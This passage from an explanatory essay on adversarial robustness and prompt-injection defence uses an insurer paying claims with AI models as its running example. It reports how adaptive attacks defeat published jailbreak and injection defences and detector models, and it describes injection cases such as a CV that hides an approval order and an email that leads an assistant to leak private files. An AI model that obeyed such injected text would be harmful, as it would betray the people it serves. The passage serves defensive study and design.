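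In his 2018 slides, Mądry reported 46% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 with the ℓ∞ limit at 8 steps of the 0–255 brightness scale, which is still the standard limit. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, tests models with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks, one of which uses only queries. In April 2026, the leaderboard's best entry was a model from *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024).

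| Model | Ordinary accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 94.78% | 0.0% |
| Mądry's research group, 2018 | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| Bartoldson and colleagues, 2024 | 93.68% | 73.71% |

Adversarial training clearly works, since the undefended model gets every attacked picture wrong. But after six years of work on one of the easiest datasets in the field, the best model still gets more than a quarter of them wrong. Carlini's *Lessons Learned from Evaluating the Robustness of Defenses to Adversarial Examples* compares the standards of different fields. An attack on a cipher should succeed with probability 2⁻¹²⁸, and cryptographers consider the cipher broken at 2⁻¹²⁷. The paper gives 2⁻³² for computer systems and 2⁻¹, or one attack in two, for machine learning. The best CIFAR-10 model has since lowered the machine-learning figure to about 2⁻².

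Scale alone probably won't make models as robust as humans. Bartoldson and colleagues trained many models of different sizes and fitted curves to the results. The curves level off at about 90% robust accuracy. The team estimates that reaching human performance would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, compared with a little over 10²¹ for their best model. Running 10³⁰ operations would take some 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading AI chips of the time.

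Part of the remaining error comes from the test itself. Three members of the team and GPT-4 reviewed the 2,629 attacked pictures that fooled the team's model. They judged 727 invalid because the attack had made the labelled object unrecognisable or replaced it with something else. Without those, the model's score rises to 79.49%. If people would also recognise every picture the model got right, average human accuracy over the whole attacked test set would be about 90%, close to where the curves level off. However, three people are a small sample, and the attack was designed to fool the model rather than people.

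### What robustness costs

The most obvious drawback of training models to resist attacks is the extra computation. Attacking every batch with ten gradient steps makes each training step take about nine times as much computation, according to Bartoldson and colleagues. Robust models also need to be larger, as Mądry showed with handwritten digits, and larger models use more computation for each prediction.

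Models that resist attack may also need more training data. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) studies an artificial problem in which each class is a cloud of points in d dimensions. One example is enough to classify ordinary points with at most 1% error. Under an ℓ∞ attack of fixed size, any learning method needs roughly √d times as many examples. With 3,072 dimensions, √d is about 55, though the proof leaves out constants that could make the actual factor larger or smaller.

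Their experiment on CIFAR-10 fits this explanation. Under attack, an adversarially trained network classified nearly all its training pictures correctly but only 47% of new ones. Without an attack, it classified about 87% of new pictures correctly, so most of the failure to generalise was specific to attacks. In a second artificial problem, where every value is either +1 or −1, rounding the inputs removed the extra need for data. Handwritten digits are nearly black and white, which may explain why Mądry reported 89% robust accuracy on them in the same slides as the 46%.

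Finally, making a model robust can lower its ordinary accuracy. Tsipras and colleagues proved that for some problems no model can be both very accurate and robust, however much data it has. In their example, one strong clue is right 95% of the time, and thousands of weak clues are each only slightly informative. Suppose there are 10,000 weak clues, each averaging 0.03 in the direction of the right answer with a standard deviation of 1. Their mean then has a standard deviation of only 0.01, so it points the right way about 99.9% of the time. An attacker who moves each weak clue by 0.06 can reverse that mean, but a change of that size barely affects the strong clue, whose value is +1 or −1.

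A model that is 99% accurate has to use the weak clues. The strong clue is wrong on 5% of inputs, and the model can afford mistakes on only 1%, so when the clues disagree it must side with the weak ones at least four times out of five. The attacker makes them disagree on the other 95% of inputs, and the model then gets at most a fifth of those right, or 19% of the total. In general, with p for the reliability of the strong clue and e for the ordinary error rate:

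robust accuracy ≤ e × p ÷ (1 − p)

A model that is 96% accurate on ordinary data can be at most 76% accurate under attack, while one that uses only the strong clue is 95% accurate in both cases. This trade-off can reverse when data are scarce. In experiments with small training sets, adversarial training improved ordinary accuracy, especially on handwritten digits, because it discouraged the model from learning accidental features.

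Later work reduced the need for labelled data more than the other requirements. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data* (Zhai, Cai and colleagues, 2019) splits adversarial error into a part that depends on the correct answers and a part that measures only whether predictions stay the same under attack. Unlabelled pictures are enough to reduce the second part. Developers have since generated the pictures themselves. Bartoldson and colleagues used 300 million synthetic pictures, compared with 50,000 in CIFAR-10's own training set. The insurer has plenty of photographs without a reliable verdict, and it could use these to reduce the second part of the error.

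The table understates how much ordinary accuracy robust models lose. Its best robust model is only 1.1 points below the undefended one, but that undefended model is a smaller and older design, and the best ordinary models now get nearly 100% on CIFAR-10. *VanillaBench* (2026) compared robust models with undefended ones of the same design and found a substantial loss, except in a set of tests with an ℓ2 limit on CIFAR-10, where some robust models matched the undefended reference.

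The insurer can now improve its earlier break-even calculation, which assumed that a robust model errs no more often under attack than otherwise. If attacks succeed at rate s against the ordinary model and at rate r against the robust one, the acceptable loss of ordinary accuracy is:

z = c_a p (s − r) ÷ (c_n (1 − p))

Again, p is the share of inputs that are attacks, while c_a and c_n are the costs of an error with and without an attack. Using the invented figures of p = 1.25%, c_a = $1,500 and c_n = $300, with s at 80%, an r of 26% lowers the acceptable loss to about 3.4 points. If s is only 20%, the same r would make the robust model worse than useless. But 26% is the failure rate under expert attacks on tiny photographs, so the insurer would have to measure r with the tricks its garages use.

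### A guarantee from random noise

A test like AutoAttack shows only that certain attacks failed. *Randomised smoothing* gives a certificate, like the one from partition voting but for changes to the input instead of the training data. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, take any classifier, run it on many copies of an input with different random noise, and return the most common answer. Let σ be the strength of the noise, p_A the probability of the most common answer and p_B the probability of the runner-up. No change with an ℓ2 size below R can alter the result, where

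R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve, so Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(0.1) is −1.28. Suppose the photograph classifier answers "genuine" on 90% of noisy copies and "fraudulent" on 10%, with σ = 0.5. Then:

R = 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.28) ≈ 0.64

The proof considers the classifier most vulnerable to attack among all those that answer "genuine" on 90% of the noisy copies. With two classes, that classifier divides the inputs along a flat boundary at right angles to the attacker's change. A change of size d lowers its share of "genuine" answers from Φ(1.28) to Φ(1.28 − d/σ). The share falls to exactly 50% at d = 0.64, so any smaller change leaves "genuine" in the majority. Every other classifier in the group does at least as well, so the owner doesn't need to know how the network works.

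With pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, a radius of 0.64 covers a change of 163 brightness steps out of 255 to a single value, or 16 steps to each of 100 values. It doesn't cover the standard CIFAR-10 attack, which can move all 3,072 values by 8 steps each, an ℓ2 distance of √3,072 × 8/255, or about 1.74. Rotating or cropping the photograph, or replacing it with a picture of another car, would usually change it by far more than that.

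As with partition voting, a certified answer can still be wrong, for instance if a garage stages the photograph. The guarantee also applies only to the majority answer over noisy copies, so an insurer that runs the classifier just once on each photograph to save time has no guarantee.

Cohen and colleagues tested the method on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. At a radius of 0.5, they could certify a correct answer for 49% of pictures, and the smoothed model's ordinary accuracy was 67%. At a radius of 3.0, which needed stronger noise, the figures were 12% and 44%. Each certificate required 100,000 noisy copies of the picture and 110 seconds on a graphics card of the time, and had at most a 0.1% chance of being wrong. Certifying one photograph for each of the insurer's 40,000 automatic payments would take a single card about 51 days a year. The insurer could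 easily manage that much computing, but it would have trouble accepting the lower accuracy.

A smoothed model also has to abstain when the vote is too close, and an attacker can push inputs towards a close vote. The insurer would send those claims to a handler, so a group of garages could fill the handlers' queue even if none of their false claims were paid.

### Language models have no standard limit

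A claimant can write any letter, so there is no natural ε for text. Researchers instead measure how often attacks succeed, so the result depends heavily on the attacker. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) re-tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. The original papers had mostly reported attack success rates near zero, often using fixed lists of known attacks. In the re-test, attackers who adapted to each defence got past most of the defences more than 90% of the time.

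Two of the defences mark or repeat the user's instructions so that the model doesn't follow text from elsewhere. As few as 1% of attacks from a fixed test set succeeded against them, but an adaptive search succeeded more than 95% of the time. Against a model trained to resist known injections, the search raised the success rate from 2% to 96%. Separate detectors that screen the model's input or output did little better. The search got past three of them more than 90% of the time and a fourth 71% of the time.

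One defence relied on a check that the attacker was not supposed to know about. The search got past it 95% of the time with knowledge of the check and 76% of the time without it, so secrecy helped but was far from enough to protect the system.

The team also ran a contest with more than 500 human attackers. On a selected set of scenarios, the automated search succeeded in 69%, while the human attackers collectively succeeded in all of them. So a system can pass a supplier's automated test and still be vulnerable to a determined person. The contest was a harsh test, however, since hundreds of people shared the work and each scenario needed only one success.

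These results don't predict what will happen at the insurer, because Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers plenty of computing power and, against the detectors, the detector's own confidence score after each try. They also warn that attack success rates for different defences aren't comparable because the tests differed. They still consider detectors useful against unsophisticated attackers, such as most of the garages. But the study shows that a low success rate on a fixed list of old attacks is almost no evidence of safety against an attacker who adapts.

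### One success in many attempts

Attack success rates are much lower in newer public tests, partly because these tests count every failed attempt. In the contest reported in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026), 464 people made 272,000 attempts to hijack 13 leading models by prompt injection, and 8,648 attempts (about 3.2%) succeeded. The rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The organisers gave the full data to the British and American government institutes that test AI models.

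Contests of this kind have become routine. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), on a model from the developer Reflection, describes one that the testing company Gray Swan built with both institutes and with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The contest ran six times between late 2025 and August 2026, so a buyer should ask which round a supplier's figure comes from.

*INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark covering many models, including older and smaller ones, found a higher average. A language model acting as judge counted 19.6% of attacked runs as compromised, while a rule-based check counted 15.4%, so the choice of judge alone changed the result by about four points. Nasr and colleagues warn that automated judges can be fooled, and they checked their successful attacks by hand. Besides hijacking models, the attacks in *INFUSE* interfered with ordinary tasks. GPT-4o-mini completed 77.5%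 of these tasks without an injection and 62.6% with one.

A rate per attempt understates the risk from someone who can keep trying. If each attempt succeeds with probability q, independently of the others, then:

chance of at least one success in n attempts = 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

| Chance per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 500 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 5% | 39% | 92% |
| 1% | 10% | 63% | 99% |
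| 8.5% | 59% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |

If 1% of injections succeed, a garage that puts one in each of its 100 automatically paid claims a year has a 63% chance of getting at least one past the model. The insurer expects 500 attempts a year, so even the best rate in the contest would make at least one success very likely.

Real attempts are not independent, so the chance of a successful attack can be higher or lower than the table shows. An attacker who learns from failures will succeed more often, and a letter that works once may work again until somebody notices. The chance can be lower because an average of 1% can hide large differences between scenarios. Suppose attacks succeed one time in ten in 10% of scenarios and never in the rest. The average is still 1%, but 100 attempts at a randomly chosen scenario have only about a 10% chance of succeeding at least once. The insurer should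 ask for results by scenario as well as the average.

The right measure depends on how much harm one successful attack can do. A padded invoice costs the insurer at most $2,000, so the expected number of successes is a good guide, and 500 attempts with a 0.5% success rate would produce two or three on average. If one success could send every claimant's medical letters to a stranger, the insurer should look at the chance that at least one attempt succeeds. Preventing that kind of loss depends mostly on how the surrounding system limits the model.

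### What a confidence score is worth

Paying a claim automatically whenever the model is very confident works on ordinary claims if the model is *calibrated*, meaning that about 99% of the predictions it makes with 99% confidence are right. This policy can fail under attack, because calibration, like ordinary error, is an average over inputs that nobody chose to cause mistakes. An attacker who raises the loss also raises the model's confidence in a mistake, which is why the classifier that mistook a pig for an airliner was more confident in the wrong answer than it had been in the right one.

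A calibration check on the insurer's own records could easily miss the problem. Suppose the model gives 10,000 honest claims a 99% score for "genuine" and is wrong about 100 of them, as that score implies. Garages then add 100 doctored claims that get the same score. The model is now wrong about 200 of 10,100 claims, or 2%, which looks like slight overconfidence, although it is wrong about every doctored claim. The insurer wouldn't see the 2% error rate either, because it records automatically paid claims as genuine.

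Withholding low-confidence predictions, as Papernot suggested, still catches ordinary mistakes and crude fraud, but high confidence doesn't justify dropping other checks. The vote share in randomised smoothing is more informative than an ordinary confidence score because it comes with a proven radius within which changes to the image won't alter the prediction, but that radius covers only small changes.

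### Judging a claim of robustness

A supplier may tell the insurer that its model is "robust" or "blocks 99% of attacks". The following questions should help the insurer judge how reliable such a claim is.

1. **What could the attacker change, and by how much?** A figure holds only for its stated limit. For one CIFAR-10 model in *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels* (2026), accuracy was 94.19% without an attack, 82.62% at a limit of 2/255 and 48.27% at 8/255, so a supplier could truthfully quote any of the three. Changing the kind of limit matters as well. *Auto-ART* (2026) tested ten models under several kinds and found an average worst-case gap of 23.5 points. For the insurer, the limit should include new photographs of the same damage, edited invoices and letters written from scratch.

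2. **Did someone design the attack for this defence?** Carlini notes that a held-out set of attacks is not an adaptive attack. The RobustBench entry in second place adds a processing step to the winner's model. It scored 75.28% under AutoAttack, which would have put it first, but 73.10% once the attack took that step into account. Another entry fell from 71.28% to 64.20% when the testers added adversarial examples built on a related model.

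3. **Did the testers try several attacks and count the worst result for each input?** If four attacks each fool a model on a different 20% of inputs, a supplier can report 80% accuracy against every one of them, while an attacker free to choose succeeds on 80% of inputs. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) puts AutoAttack's popularity down to its mix of attacks, its fixed settings and its automatic checks that each search has run long enough.

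4. **Do the results make sense?** Carlini recommends plotting accuracy against the size of the allowed change. Accuracy should never rise as the limit loosens, and with no limit at all it should reach 0%. An attack with many steps should always do better than one with a single step. If it doesn't, the attack is probably failing for technical reasons and the model may not be robust at all. Trying random noise and attacks that use no gradients can expose the same fault.

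5. **How many tries did the attackers get, and what did they see after each one?** A short test can't establish a low rate. If 300 independent attempts all fail, the true success rate could still be as high as 1% (with 95% confidence), which over 100 attempts means the 63% from the table. The attempts should come from people as well as software. A tester for the insurer should have at least the feedback that a garage gets, and preferably the scores too, in case they leak.

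6. **Who decided what counted as a success?** If a model did the judging, the supplier should have had people check a sample of its decisions, including some of the supposed failures.

7. **What does the defence cost honest users?** The supplier should report ordinary accuracy against the best undefended model of the same design, along with the extra computing time and the share of honest inputs the defence blocks. A detector that wrongly stops 1% of letters would send about 400 of the insurer's 40,000 automatic payments to a handler each year. At 20 minutes each (another invented figure), that is about 133 hours of work, which the insurer can set against the frauds the detector catches.

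## Letting predictions trigger actions

Some doctored claims will get past the insurer's models, regardless of the test results. How much these claims cost depends on which actions the models' outputs can trigger.

Any program that receives a model's output should check it as carefully as text typed into a form on a public website. A claimant writes the letter that the language model reads, so the claimant partly controls what the model returns.

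### From an output to a payment

The insurer should start by listing what each output may trigger. A score from the photograph classifier can lead to a payment, a request for another photograph, or a referral to a handler. The score alone should never lead to a refusal, because the model's mistakes would then leave honest claimants unpaid. The language model may return only a date, a type of damage from a fixed list, and a repair total. The payment program rejects anything else, including a total that exceeds the invoice. It takes the bank account from the insurer's own records and never from the letter. An injected order to pay a different account therefore cannot reach the payment program, although a false repair total still can.

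OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for companies, warns that a valid credential may let an agent into a system without establishing which actions it is authorised to take. If the insurer's language model runs under an account that can read every policy and issue any payment, one letter containing injected instructions could let an attacker do the same. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's NCSC, David C recommended that when a language model processes information from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. The rule came from an online exchange between the programmer Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista. A garage can file a claim and see the result, so a model reading the garage's letter shouldn't be able to open other customers' files. Narrow permissions also help when nobody has injected anything.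 In 2026, AI developers disclosed several incidents in which agents under test reached other organisations' real systems.

An action the insurer can undo needs less checking beforehand. The insurer could hold each automatic payment for three days, or deduct a false payment from what it owes the garage the following month. It can't recover money that way from a claimant who wants cash in a new bank account, so those claims should go to a handler.

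For the remaining automatic payments, the insurer can require a second signal that agrees with the model. A parts supplier's sales record is a better choice than a second photograph classifier, because a garage can't change the record by editing a picture. Adversarial examples that fool one classifier often fool another. Raff and colleagues discuss a printed patch that stops face-recognition software from identifying anyone who wears it on a hat, though a guard would probably notice the patch.

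Suppose, for illustration, that doctored claims get past the models 80% of the time and past a check of the sales record 30% of the time. If the two checks fail independently, 24% of attempts succeed, and 500 attempts cost the insurer $180,000, compared with $600,000 with the models alone. The saving shrinks if garages start buying parts and returning them after the check.

The system should abstain, or refer the claim without deciding it, when it lacks a good basis for paying. Low confidence should trigger a referral, but an attacker can raise the model's confidence, so the insurer needs other triggers too. These could include a missing field, a letter that doesn't match the photographs, or too many claims at once. The average garage gets about two automatic payments a week, and the insurer might refer all of a garage's claims after the sixth payment in a week. If the handlers fall behind,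 the referred claims should wait, because paying them to clear the backlog would reward garages for flooding the queue.

A person should decide the claim when the amount is high, when the insurer couldn't recover the money, or when the signals disagree. Whether a person should also review ordinary small claims depends on the cost.

### What a review is worth

Let q be the chance that a claim is a manipulation the models have passed, c the share of those that a reviewer catches, L the loss from each, and r the cost of a review. Reviewing the claim pays if:

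q × c × L > r

Suppose, using invented figures, that a 20-minute review costs $12, reviewers catch 90% of manipulations, and each missed manipulation costs the insurer $1,500. Reviewing every claim then saves money if q, the share of automatic payments that are successful manipulations, is above about 0.9%. The insurer optimistically estimates 100 successful manipulations among 40,000 automatic payments, or 0.25%, so reviewing every claim would lose money. If attackers adapt and 400 succeed, q rises to 1%, and reviewing every claim would save slightly more than it costs.

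The insurer could instead review only the 4,000 most doubtful claims, for $48,000. If this catches 60% of the successful manipulations, it saves $90,000 of the $150,000 loss. But attackers who adapt may learn to keep their claims out of this group, so that selective review catches only 10%. The table adds the cost of review to the remaining loss.

| Policy | Attackers don't adapt | Attackers adapt and avoid the doubtful group |
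|---|---|---|
| No review | $150,000 | $600,000 |
| Review the 4,000 most doubtful | $108,000 | $588,000 |
| Review all 40,000 | $495,000 | $540,000 |

Selective review is the cheapest policy in the first case but barely better than no review in the second. Once attackers know how to avoid the doubtful group, the model's choice of claims is little better than random selection. If the insurer picked 4,000 claims at random, it would see 10% and catch 9% of all manipulated claims.

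Attackers can't avoid a random sample. The insurer could therefore review the 3,000 most doubtful claims and 1,000 chosen at random from the rest. If manipulations were spread evenly, reviewers would find about two a year in the random sample under the optimistic estimate and about nine if attackers had adapted. The insurer could tell from the count which column of the table applies, though at 1,000 randomly chosen claims a year that would take months.

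Full review has only a small advantage in the second column. If reviewers catch less than 82% of the manipulations, selective review is cheaper, and below 80% the insurer would do better with no review. Full review would also at best break even if the insurer could recover a fifth of the $600,000 by deducting false payments from what it owes the garages, though it can only recover money from frauds it discovers.

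### How often reviewers accept wrong advice

A catch rate of 90% may be too optimistic because of *automation bias*, the tendency to rely too much on automated output and discount evidence against it. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) separates errors of commission, in which people follow wrong advice, from errors of omission, in which they miss a problem that the system didn't flag. A handler reviewing claims that the models have already passed could easily make either error.

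The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, who asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms. The radiologists saw suggested ratings that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figure fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

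If the insurer's handlers caught only 45.5% of doctored claims, full review against adaptive attackers would cost $480,000 and leave a loss of $327,000. The total of $807,000 is well above the $600,000 the insurer would lose without review.

Finding fraud is a different task from rating mammograms, and the researchers staged the advice and made it wrong unusually often. The insurer's handlers would see about one bad recommendation in 100 claims, so they would have fewer mistakes to miss but also less reason to stay alert.

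Other medical studies also found that wrong advice does harm. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* tested 223 health professionals on a simulated diagnosis task. Correct AI advice made them much more likely to decide accurately, but wrong advice made them less accurate than they were without help. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, a language model's suggestions helped less experienced physicians but not specialists, and the benefit was much smaller when the suggestions were biased. Showing the fraud score to new handlers might therefore help them most on ordinary claims and mislead them most on doctored ones.

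Some evidence also suggests that professionals do better at their own jobs than in experiments. Of the studies collected in *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025), nine found automation bias and four did not. These four all tested experts on tasks that fitted their work. Three other studies did find bias under such conditions, but their evidence for it was much weaker. Five of the nine used paid online workers, who had no stake in the answers and a reason to finish quickly.

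This makes 45.5% look pessimistic for experienced handlers, but a handler with a daily quota also has a reason to finish quickly. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that the size and persistence of the bias seem to depend on the task, the interface and whether people are accountable for the result. The insurer controls the interface and whether its handlers are accountable.

Adding an explanation to the score often doesn't stop people from relying on it too much. According to *AI Watchdog* (2026), explanations reduced over-reliance across five studies with 731 participants only when checking the answer took less effort than solving the task alone. The insurer should therefore make checking easy. A list of prices beside the invoice would probably help a handler more than a paragraph on why the model rated the claim genuine.

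Asking people to decide before they see the machine's advice has reduced the bias more reliably. But three measures of this general kind failed in a study of 373 people judging psychiatric patients' risk of violence. *Human-AI Collaboration in Accounting Judgment* (2026) adds that compulsory checks take up scarce time, can become a formality, and may make reviewers stick to a mistaken first opinion.

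If deciding first adds five minutes to each review, the cost per review rises from $12 to $15. That adds $12,000 a year for the 4,000 selected claims, or $120,000 for all 40,000, and full review would no longer save money even against attackers who adapt. The insurer could use the slower procedure for the selected claims and mix in some known false ones to measure how many its handlers catch. The whole calculation depends on that number, which the insurer would otherwise have to guess.

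### Why instructions and data get mixed up

An agent with tools such as a payment system or an email account needs further protection, because text it reads may change which tools it uses and how.

David C explains the weakness by comparing it with SQL injection, which is much older. SQL is a language that programs use to send commands to databases. In an SQL injection, an attacker types a command into a field meant for data, such as a surname, and the database runs it. Programmers can prevent this with *parameterised queries*, which keep the command separate from the data so that the database never treats the data as a command.

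Language models have no equivalent. The developer's instructions and the claimant's letter reach the model as a single series of tokens, and the model predicts the next token from all of them. In David C's example, a recruiter's system prompts a model to score a CV, and the CV contains a hidden instruction to approve the candidate for interview. Nothing inside the model marks the recruiter's prompt as an order and the hidden instruction as part of a document. He thinks developers may therefore never eliminate prompt injection the way they can eliminate SQL injection.

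He compares the model to a *confused deputy*, the security term for a privileged program that a less privileged person tricks into acting for them. Programmers can usually fix a confused deputy, but he calls language models "inherently confusable" and advises designers to limit the damage instead.

Marking outside text, for instance with tags, makes injection harder. Blocking known phrases is less useful because an attacker can reword an instruction in endless ways. A second model that checks for injections is also vulnerable to them. In an example from Stanford CS 155, the injected text includes an instruction to answer "No" to all questions, so the second model answers "No" when asked whether the text contains an injection.

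The same lecture describes a flaw found in Microsoft 365 Copilot in June 2025. An outsider could steal confidential data by sending an email, even if the recipient didn't click on anything. The assistant could both read a stranger's message and reach private files, so the attacker needed no access of their own.

David C therefore gives priority to safeguards that don't use a language model, such as the payment program's fixed fields. He also recommends logging the model's inputs, outputs and tool calls, including failed calls, because attackers usually have to refine an injection before it works. An investigator should read a garage's letters if they keep producing output that the payment program rejects.

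### Fixing the plan before reading the letter

An agent is harder to hijack if it chooses its steps before it reads any untrusted text. Willison proposed splitting the work between two models. A privileged model reads the user's request and chooses the steps but never reads untrusted text, which goes to a quarantined model that has no tools.

In 2025, Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich built this idea into CaMeL (Capabilities for Machine Learning). Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, explain how it works. Suppose an employee of the insurer asks an agent to read a claim letter and pay the repair total to the garage:

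1. The privileged model turns the request into a short program that fetches the letter, extracts the total, looks up the garage's account and pays.
2. The quarantined model reads the letter and returns the total.
3. An interpreter runs the program and labels each value with its source and with who may read it.
4. Before each use of a tool, the interpreter checks those labels against the owner's policies. One policy might say that an account number must come from the insurer's records.

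An injection in the letter can change the total, but it can't add a step that emails the customer file to a stranger. The labels matter because an attacker may not need to add a step. If the program took the account number from the letter, a false number would redirect the payment.

CaMeLoT, a system by Nikolaou and colleagues, adds a check of the whole program before any tool runs. It maps every path the program could take and tests the map against rules about the order of steps. For example, a security team may require approval before an agent disconnects a computer from the network. CaMeL alone would detect a missing approval only when it reached that step, after running the earlier ones. CaMeLoT rejects the program before it runs and returns the offending path so that the model can repair the program. Because CaMeLoT simplifies loops, it may reject some safe programs.

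### What the protection costs

Agents protected in this way finish fewer tasks. Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues (2025) report in *Indirect Prompt Injections* that CaMeL completed 53.6% of ordinary tasks on AgentDojo, a standard test of injection against agents, compared with 83.0% for an undefended agent using the same model. They took CaMeL's figure from its published results, which they couldn't fully reproduce, so the gap is approximate. CaMeL also uses about 2.8 times as many input tokens and 2.7 times as many output tokens.

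If reading a letter costs two cents (another invented figure), CaMeL's extra tokens would cost the insurer less than $1,500 a year for 40,000 claims. Unfinished tasks would cost much more, about $140,000 a year if 29 in every 100 went unfinished and handlers took them over at $12 each.

In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) reran CaMeL on AgentDojo's 16 banking tasks, three times each, with two models. Without its policy checks, CaMeL completed 67% of the runs with one model and 71% with the other. With the checks, it completed 37.5% with each model, because the policies ruled out many of the tasks. With only 16 tasks, these figures are uncertain by more than 20 points either way.

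Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, tested groups of agents that delegate work to one another, each running CaMeL with no policies switched on. Success on a set of industrial maintenance tasks fell by 21.6 percentage points on average across five models, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest, Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. On a separate test, CaMeL cut the share of successful injections from 12.9% to 0.2%. Two older models accounted for most of the 12.9%, and GPT-5.5 resisted every attack even without CaMeL. Peters-Gill and colleagues caution that stronger attacks, adapted to the defence, might still have worked.

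Most of the failed tasks needed a step that nobody could have foreseen. If a letter mentions a second invoice, an ordinary agent can open that invoice, but a CaMeL agent can only do what its program already allows. In some tests, one agent returned data for the wrong period and the next agent treated the data as correct.

Fixed plans hurt the insurer less than these averages suggest, because the tests give an agent many different tasks, while the insurer does the same few things 40,000 times a year. An engineer can write the program once, test it on old claims, and add a step for second invoices. Fixed plans are a much bigger burden for a general assistant that has to plan for every new request.

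### Where the protection stops

Running CaMeL in each agent doesn't protect the whole group. Peters-Gill and colleagues asked a coordinating agent to send a summary of job applicants to a colleague, Julie. The database contained an injected order to email the data to an outsider. The coordinator treated the order as data, but included the summary containing it in a request to the agent that sends messages. That agent treated the entire request as coming from its user and emailed the outsider as well.

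Their fix sends instructions and data between agents through separate channels, and an interpreter keeps any value returned by a tool out of the instructions. No attack in the test succeeded against this version, but it reduced task success by a further 3.2 points on average. The insurer should do the same if its letter-reading model passes work to another model. The second model should receive the repair total as a number, never as a sentence written by the first model.

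CaMeL also fails to label some values that reveal secrets. Garby and colleagues describe a program that changes a public value only if a customer's balance is low. If the balance is high, CaMeL doesn't label the unchanged value as secret, yet anyone who sees that value can infer that the balance is high. The researchers' alternative, which has mathematically proven tracking, completed about twice as many of the banking tasks as CaMeL did with its policies on. This is partly because the planning model can approve particular untrusted data for use before seeing it.

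Only two of 1,296 attacks on this system succeeded. In both, the user had asked the agent to read a file and make the payment described in it, and the attacker had replaced the contents with a false payment request. CaMeL's designers found the same kind of failure and placed it outside the attacks they meant to stop. The agent does exactly what the user asked, so no rule about who gives the orders can detect the attack.

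For the insurer, this exception is close to the ordinary case, because a claim letter comes from a stranger and states how much to pay. CaMeL can prevent the letter's contents from affecting which other files are opened or which account is paid, but it can't check whether the garage replaced the door. The insurer still needs the $2,000 limit, the sales record and the handlers to guard against false claims.

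### Simpler designs and their limits

Bhagwatkar and colleagues question whether such elaborate designs are necessary. They put a second model between the agent and its tools to remove suspicious instructions from everything the tools return. On AgentDojo, no attack succeeded, and the agent completed 74.1% of ordinary tasks, far more than with CaMeL. On another benchmark, 16.3% of attacks still succeeded, though some of these were harmless-looking actions that the benchmark counted as attacks.

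They also conclude that the benchmarks are too easy, and propose attacks that adapt after each failure. That conclusion weakens the case for all the filters, including their own. Their filter adds little enough overhead to be worth adding to a fixed plan, but an injection can fool it too, so the insurer shouldn't give the agent wider permissions because of it.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) gives designers a quick test that needs no special interpreter. Until someone can reliably detect prompt injection, an agent working without supervision should have at most two of three properties in a session:

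- it processes untrustworthy inputs
- it has access to sensitive systems or private data
- it can change something or communicate with the outside

An agent that needs all three must have a person's approval or another reliable check. Meta's example is an email assistant that reads messages from strangers, has access to the private inbox and can send replies. An attacker could send a spam message instructing it to forward the inbox to them. The owner can prevent this by letting the assistant read only messages from trusted senders, keeping it away from private data, or having a person approve each reply.

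An agent that read the insurer's letters, looked up customers and made payments would have all three properties. The insurer can instead give each letter to a model with no access to customer records and no tools, and let an ordinary program look up the account and pay. Meta also allows an agent to change its access partway through a session. For instance, it could search the web for part prices, then permanently lose its outside connection before opening the customer's file.

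The rule is easy to apply because it ignores the size of the possible harm. An agent that can pay $20 and one that can pay $2 million have the same three properties. Meta says the rule doesn't replace giving each agent only the privileges it needs, and doesn't prevent lesser harm, such as false information in an answer. A model that only summarises letters for handlers could satisfy the rule and still describe a suspicious claim as routine.

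Human approval is the weakest part. Meta acknowledges that a user may blindly confirm a warning, and the experiments on automation bias suggest that users would do this often if nearly every request were harmless. The insurer should rarely ask for approval. When it does, it should show the handler the amount, the recipient and the original invoice instead of the agent's description of them.

David C writes that if a system can't tolerate the remaining risk, it may not be a good use for a language model. Changing a customer's bank details at the insurer is probably such a case. An ordinary form and a phone call to the number already on file would be enough, and instructions written in a letter couldn't manipulate either step.

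## Adding up the costs and checking that the rules are kept

The insurer can now add up what it would cost to follow all three rules more strictly. Suppose it takes one extra measure for each rule (all figures are invented):

- For the data rule, it stops training on photographs that nobody has verified. The classifier's error rate rises from 4% to 5%, so it gets 400 more of the 40,000 claims wrong each year. At $60 each, that costs $24,000.
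- For the access rule, it checks who owns and runs each of its 400 garages. At $150 a garage, that costs $60,000.
- For the prediction rule, handlers review the 4,000 most doubtful claims, which costs $48,000.

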